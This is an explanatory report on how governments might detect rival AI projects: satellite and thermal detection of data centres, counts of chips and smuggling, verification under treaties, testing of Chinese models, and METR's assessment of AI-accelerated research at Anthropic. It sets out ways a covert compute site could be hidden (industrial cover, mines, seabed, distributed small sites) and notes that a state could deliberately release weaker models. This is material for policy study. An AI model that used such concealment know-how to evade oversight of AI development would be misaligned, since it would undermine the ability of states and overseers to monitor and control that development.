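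Few countries are likely to have built a bomb without anyone noticing. Most countries that build one eventually test it, and even Israel's undeclared arsenal became known through a former employee. The missing cases are more likely to be small or abandoned projects, or secret parts of programmes that analysts thought they understood.

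## Finding AI chips and data centres

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them harder to hide than Iran's enriched uranium, which is compact enough to hide in a tunnel. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had catalogued 96 AI data centres by November 2026. Of these, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws the most power, at 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work).

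No state could keep sites like these secret for long. Smaller or disguised sites are harder to find, as are chips that have left the official market. How much this matters depends on the minimum hardware a dangerous project would need, which nobody knows.

### Cooling, power and construction

AI chips give off so much heat that most data centres need cooling equipment too big to fit indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite pictures: rectangular cooling units topped with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free satellite images are also sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the roofs.

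The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do. Epoch's researchers count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that work out how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, gives a capacity of about 212 MW.

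The method can give badly wrong estimates when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

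Epoch's researchers usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report or another database before they look for it in satellite images. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after *The New York Times* reported data centres in the area. They searched for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana. For other sites they used air-quality permits, a tax agreement and Elon Musk's social media posts.

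A Chinese intelligence service watching the United States can read all of this too, but an American service watching China can't count on finding similar permits. Chinese substations also often sit inside plain rectangular buildings. And the American service has many sites to check. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington research group SCSP, counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

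Thermal images can show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image in which the cooling systems and transformers of a large site in Rockdale are visibly hot. The computers there were mining bitcoin, but the heat showed only that they were running.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared sites of different sizes to see where detection breaks down. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. For sites that nobody is deliberately hiding, they found a sharp change at about 10 MW:

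| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | How easily satellites could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive to find |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers are unusual for a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

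The main evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they are relying on a single study and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. However, recognising data centres in a sample is easier than searching a whole country for them.

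Electricity records would be of limited help in finding AI data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. To get the records, an outsider would need the utility's cooperation or would have to hack its computers, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them.

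Satellites reveal power use better than computing capacity, and newer chips provide more capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028. At the current ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 MW. At the projected ratio they would need about 4.4 MW, which is below the smallest size at which Clymer's program has a record of success. The threshold in the table could be out of date within two years, even if satellites and software stay as good as they are.

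Whether 10,000 H100-equivalents is a dangerous amount depends on where governments set the limit for training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, while a competing proposal, *A Narrow Path*, sets the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would pass the stricter limit in a day and a half but take four years to reach the looser one. With 100,000, reaching the looser limit would take about five months. The stricter proposal would also require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

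### Hiding a large site

A state running a covert project would try to remove the signs that analysts look for in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares ways to hide a site at the top of that range. Building on the seabed is feasible but demanding. Satellites and supply records would probably reveal the construction, and maintenance ships might reveal the site later. Its heat would be visible only in very shallow or calm water. A site in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the construction as mining. The easiest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where nobody would notice deliveries or staff coming and going.

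North Korea hid its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in much the same way. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would also have to get rid of roughly 100 MW of heat, so the best cover might be a factory that is expected to run hot. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help expose it, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

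A state might also divide the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods of distributed training to let data centres in different places work as one. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have cooling equipment no more noticeable than a hospital's. But the sites would have to exchange data that normally stays on one building's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. They would also need more guards and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project.

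### Counting the chips

Analysts can also start from the factories and work forwards. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and chip sellers tell investors roughly how much they have sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses such disclosures, together with analysts' estimates and press reports, to work out who owns the world's AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten took these totals from it:

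| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch names | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese buyers, grouped together | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

These figures are given as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total above 15 million in January 2026, also in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, while 60 of Nvidia's older A100s count as 19.

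Epoch can name the owner of much more hardware than it can locate. In November 2025 its catalogue of sites covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That would be about 3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By 3 December 2026 Epoch had raised its estimate to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The five largest sites now have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole catalogue had a year earlier.

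Most of the hardware missing from Epoch's catalogue is probably not hidden. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it has missed many smaller ones that nobody tried to conceal. A government with its own satellites and more staff could find many of them. Hardware's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence of a covert project.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how big a hidden project could be. They think further work could identify most of the owners outside the named companies, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough maximum for a single hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because it allows a cluster almost as large as Colossus 2. It may also be too low if the state itself is hiding the chips, because a government could order companies to move chips they openly own into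 a secret building without changing Epoch's ownership figures.

### Detection under an agreement

States that agreed to limit AI could declare their chips and let each other check. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, with inspectors visiting declared data centres to count a random sample. Cameras could then show whether anyone moved the chips. Tracking new chips would be easier, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. If that tracking worked, inspectors would only have to find the chips that existed before the agreement.

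Chips could also report their location. Each chip would answer timed signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show how far it was from each server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a capable state, and expected more secure ones to take at least two years.

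The most optimistic estimate, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies the future of AI, is that such measures could let the United States and China find 98.5% of existing AI chips. In July 2026 the project published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of its contributors on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the two countries would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both could audit. Most existing chips are in sites too large to hide, and the sellers' customer records would help find the rest.

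The project also modelled how much AI compute China could hide, assuming that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out its part competently. The project estimated that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find the covert effort later. That is less than 1% of the roughly 200 million in the world by early 2029 in the scenario, but more than Colossus 2 has today.

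By the project's calculations, a covert effort of that size would fall far behind: a state with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that recursive self-improvement might produce. The estimate depends on how much the state could learn from the open projects. A better training method can reach a covert project much more easily than a shipment of chips can, so the plan is to make progress by adding hardware and to limit the discovery of new methods.

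No one has tested the 98.5% figure, and it depends on American leaders making consistently good decisions. Inspectors in South Africa could account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 5%. Chips should be easier to account for because inspectors can count them one by one. But South Africa had already given up its weapons, whereas the modelling assumes that China is trying to cheat.

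### Detection by spying alone

MAIM would have to work before any such agreement existed. States could photograph each other's sites from orbit without permission, but they could not send inspectors or demand electricity records. They would have to recruit informants, break into computers or intercept messages to learn what a photograph could not show.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centres could be the main way to enforce an agreement, because states could too easily build them or hide AI chips among other computers. They think such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which is five times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten call mostly detectable. The estimates differ chiefly because Scher and Thiergart assume that a capable state is trying to hide the site. That assumption suits MAIM better, since a state that expected sabotage would have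 a strong reason to hide its data centres.

Even without an agreement, the United States could ask Nvidia, an American company, for its customer records. China has no such access, but American companies announce many of their largest sites. Each country therefore knows a good deal about part of the other's hardware. The United States knows least about the chips that China makes itself or buys through smugglers.

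### China's uncertain total

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the figure of 1.12 million for Chinese buyers covers Huawei's chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally. The figure excludes chips smuggled into China after the United States restricted exports, and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch estimated the smuggling in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and for cases that never became public, guessing that the public had learned of 10% to 80% of all smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many each seemed to sell. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The think tank CNAS (2025)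 had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though it thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand.

One alleged case suggests that chips can go missing even when the seller is looking for them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch said the other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or may have been somewhere else.

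China had an estimated 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting legal purchases and Epoch's range for smuggled chips. An analyst who counted only legal purchases could underestimate the total by more than a factor of two. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1947, when they relied on low figures for Soviet uranium.

Huawei's production adds to the uncertainty because foreign analysts have no American sales records for its chips, and much of the evidence about them is private. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its section on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as containing a great deal of previously private information. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese chips as less powerful and less available than American ones.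 They would still be attractive for a covert project because no foreign seller would know where they went.

Companies can rent computing power abroad, so a data centre's location doesn't reveal who is using it. American satellites might have a perfect view of a data centre in Malaysia, where Epoch has catalogued one of the world's five largest sites by power, but the images wouldn't show which companies were using it. When Epoch published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, American export rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips overseas. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

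American officials could learn more from licence applications about who is renting which chips. However, Chinese companies that lose access may turn to smuggled chips or Huawei's, which are harder to count. The owner of a rented cluster has customer records, and the United States can often ask the host country's government for help. Closing these clusters to Chinese users might therefore slow their work but also make it harder to follow.

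### What the chips are doing

Even precise measurements of a site may not show what it is used for. Epoch has estimated the Omaha site's power, computing capacity and cost, and knows that Google owns the chips. But it lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user, because Google divides its hardware among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. Contracts between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret, so knowing who owns a site may not reveal who uses it.

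Identifying a data centre's user would not reveal what the computing is for, which is the most important question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much computing five leading AI developers use, but gives one figure for each that combines research, training and inference (running finished models). A laboratory could use the same building to train a new model, run thousands of AI systems as researchers or answer customers' questions, and could switch between these uses without adding cooling fans to the roof.

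## Judging the capability of a rival's released models

When a company releases an AI model, outsiders can test its capabilities, wherever it was trained. Weapons analysts could seldom test a rival's weapons directly. Americans had to infer what a Soviet missile could do from the radio signals it sent in flight, whereas anyone can download and run many of the best Chinese models. Yet DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, and testers' estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones still differ by several months.

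### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had been publishing models and technical papers since late 2023. In August 2024 its engineers described a cluster they had built from 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. That September OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model two months later. In late December it published V3, the general model on which it built R1, with a paper explaining how its engineers had trained it.

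R1 followed on 20 January 2025, free for anyone to download. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 137, and the full o1, released that December, scored 143. R1 was unusually close to the American lead but hadn't overtaken it.

A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips after all. They were alarmed by a training cost of less than $6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier in the V3 paper.

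Arnold suggests in AI Frontiers that American intelligence gave no warning, but the only evidence offered is that officials were surprised. Nobody outside government knows what the agencies told officials in secret. If the agencies gave no warning, they still had adequate sources, because a competent reader of DeepSeek's papers could have expected a strong reasoning model by the end of 2024. The failure would be like the CIA's neglect of the Bitterfeld calcium reports in 1947, and easier to fix than an inability to collect the evidence.

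A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the department for months while its leaders hesitated.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek's V3 paper reported that training the model took 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million. DeepSeek noted that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 it put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

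The figure of 2.8 million hours is believable. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at the top speed given earlier, 2.8 million hours would be enough for 2 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek needed to average only about a sixth of that speed.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chip supply differed more. Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's proposers, told CNBC that the company had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought many were weaker models made for China and that the servers cost well over a billion dollars.

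A company can own a billion dollars of servers and still complete a training run for $5.6 million. The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat one successful run, and the billion is closer to the cost of a company that can discover how to do it.

### Efficiency and the size of a hidden project

R1 also showed that a chip count can reveal little about a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scores 126 on the index. R1 scored 139 with less than a fifth of the computing. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released weeks after R1, took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 90 times as many as R1, and the version Epoch tested also scored 139. R1 had the benefit of reasoning at length before it answered, which that version of Grok 3 did not do, but an analyst who ranked the two by computing power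 would still have wrongly placed Grok 3 far ahead.

A developer can also improve a model greatly without using much more computing. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, and Epoch estimates that it took the same amount of computing to train as the original. But in tests by CAISI (2025), the update solved 45% of a set of real software problems, up from 25%, and 36% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 17%.

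Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed could repeat R1's final training in about six days. A thousand would take two months, and satellites would struggle to find a site that small. The looser of the two proposed limits on training runs is 250 times the computation R1 used.

However, R1 matched a level that OpenAI had already reached. Catching up takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can study what the leader has released, as the Soviets did with the American bomb. R1 is therefore good evidence that a small hidden project could reproduce a recent model, but much weaker evidence that such a project could get ahead of everyone else.

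### Testing a published model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. An agency that has them can run the model on its own servers as often as it likes, and the developer can't watch, refuse or change the answers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, from a public website. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up properly.

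CAISI scores models as if they were students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

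CAISI published its first report on Chinese models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models, including R1, on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's best. Kimi solved 40% of one set of hacking exercises, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

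CAISI gave its estimate for V4 Pro in months, putting it about eight months behind the American lead and level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | Questions public? | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
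| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only to a few outsiders | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the two tests whose questions are not public, which suggests that some of its other scores came from practice on similar questions. But it also did badly on the public hacking challenges. A simpler explanation for much of the table is that a test can't measure the gap between two models when both get nearly everything right.

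In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had ranked it above Opus 4.7 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived on 16 July and caused another round of alarm. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. This time the testers needed only a week to publish. CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, and since Moonshot had not yet released the weights, the way it hosted the model limited them to a few tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results:

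- On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to take full control of the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models to between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models managed six and seven.

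Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall on the Chrome test, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Other governments have begun similar work. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

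CAISI is part of the US government, which wants China to appear behind in AI. The commerce secretary responded to CAISI's first report by declaring that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before seeing any results, and researchers outside government have also found that Chinese models lag American ones by several months.

### How many months behind?

Testers usually estimate how far a Chinese model lags by counting the months since an American model first reached the same score. They use different models and tests. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones and, separately, open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used only Epoch's tests of hacking ability. The software organisation Mozilla put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's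 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The think tank CNAS estimated 3 to 12 months in a report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models and best models overall | 3 |
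| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6, or 4 in hacking |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Chinese open models and American models | 4 |
| CNAS, 2026 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 12 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 |

Every estimate puts American models ahead, but the size of the lead depends on how it is calculated as well as on the tests. Epoch's four-month lag for 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Both figures are correct, but only the second grows when a new American model raises the top score, which can jump several points in a day. The four-month figure measures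 how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese score, and a new release doesn't change that.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's K2.6, released in April 2026, is 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, a spread equal to about nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike, so the ranking of the models is more certain than the range suggests.

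Press reports add figures that are harder to compare. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that a new Moonshot model matched an American one within 93 days but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index, so the American model was evidently not among the best. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3%, which means little without knowing the test, since gaps vary by test. V4 Pro, for example, was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on science questions and 34 behind on rewriting programs.

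The published estimates differ by a few months. That hardly matters to a company choosing a model, but it could matter a great deal under MAIM, because a lead of a few months at the start of a recursion might be decisive.

### What distorts the scores

Developers choose which results to publish and can tune a model to well-known tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 looked much weaker in the hacking tests a week later. Secret test questions help correct for tuning, but a state that expected sabotage would want to seem less capable. It could release a model weaker than its best, and secret questions would not reveal the better one.

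Chinese companies have also reportedly trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build K3. These accusations come from officials who favour restrictions on Chinese AI, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results.

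If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as they have been accused of doing, a Chinese model's score partly reflects the quality of the American model and is weaker evidence that its developer could advance alone. The score still matters, because a copied ability to write software or break into networks is just as useful. A state that starts by copying also may not need to do so for long, as the history of Soviet spying shows.

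Other errors make models look weaker than they are. CAISI found that using Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. CAISI's scores for fixing software tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different tools and less computing power. Users keep finding better tools and prompts for months after a release, so an early test is closer to a minimum than to a full measure. Repeating a test can also change the score a little. GLM-5.2 got 21% on the Chrome flaws in one CAISI report and 24% in another report two weeks later.

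All of these tests, finally, measure what a company has chosen to release, which may be months behind what it has.

### Who can learn more from the other's models

American analysts can learn more about China's released models than Chinese analysts can about America's. The weights reveal a model's size and design, such as K3's 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and Chinese developers often publish papers on their training methods. Epoch can therefore estimate how much computing went into most leading Chinese models of 2025, but it lists the figure as "Unknown" for many of their American counterparts, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

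A Chinese analyst has to test American models through their developers' servers, where filters block many requests about hacking and biology, so it can be hard to tell whether a model's failure to help reflects a refusal or a lack of ability. CAISI avoids this problem with American models because the companies let it test versions with those filters switched off. In the K3 assessment, the two governments did not name the American models used to calculate the averages.

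But American agencies and companies publish a great deal. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which Chinese analysts could more easily try themselves. They could thus learn roughly how good the restricted model was from an American government website. Chinese developers can also learn from these reports which of their weaknesses Washington has noticed.

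The American advantage also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. Some already keep certain models private. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. The House committee thinks that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent on them, and that the companies have begun trying to make money from that dependence. A company that expects to earn more by keeping its best model private has a good reason to stop publishing weights, and a government project aimed at superintelligence would probably never publish them.

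## Detecting progress inside AI laboratories

AI companies use their own models for AI research, and can do so for months before outsiders get to test them. An intelligence recursion would therefore probably begin with models that no foreign analyst had seen. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed some of what was happening in their laboratories. Their disclosures give a rough idea of how much access an observer would need to tell that a recursion was near.

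### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, probably saw more inside Anthropic than most spies could. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing and staffing. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, some of whom could explain what the numbers meant. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

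In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The published part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's analysts dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally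 well. Including other laboratories' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers had no agreed view on AI's share.

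Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the published assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even an unredacted copy might not have given a foreign intelligence service a clear answer, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

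Anthropic had already reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

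A spy who stole the private report in August would have learned that Anthropic was less certain than it sounded, but the number would hardly have changed. Anthropic's previous report, from February, might have been even less useful. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about risk.

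### How little showed from outside

METR published its finding 13 months after the date from which it measured the faster rate. Some delay is hard to avoid, because a change of pace takes time to show up in test scores. The top score on Epoch's public index rises by about 14 points a year, so a laboratory that doubled that pace would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is within the uncertainty in a single model's score. To detect the change, an analyst would need scores from several models spread over many months.

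Released models also gave an incomplete picture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at them could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the unreleased models make this hard to believe ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

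Other public evidence did point to faster progress, but did not establish the cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which could have been developed without any automation of AI research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate rose.

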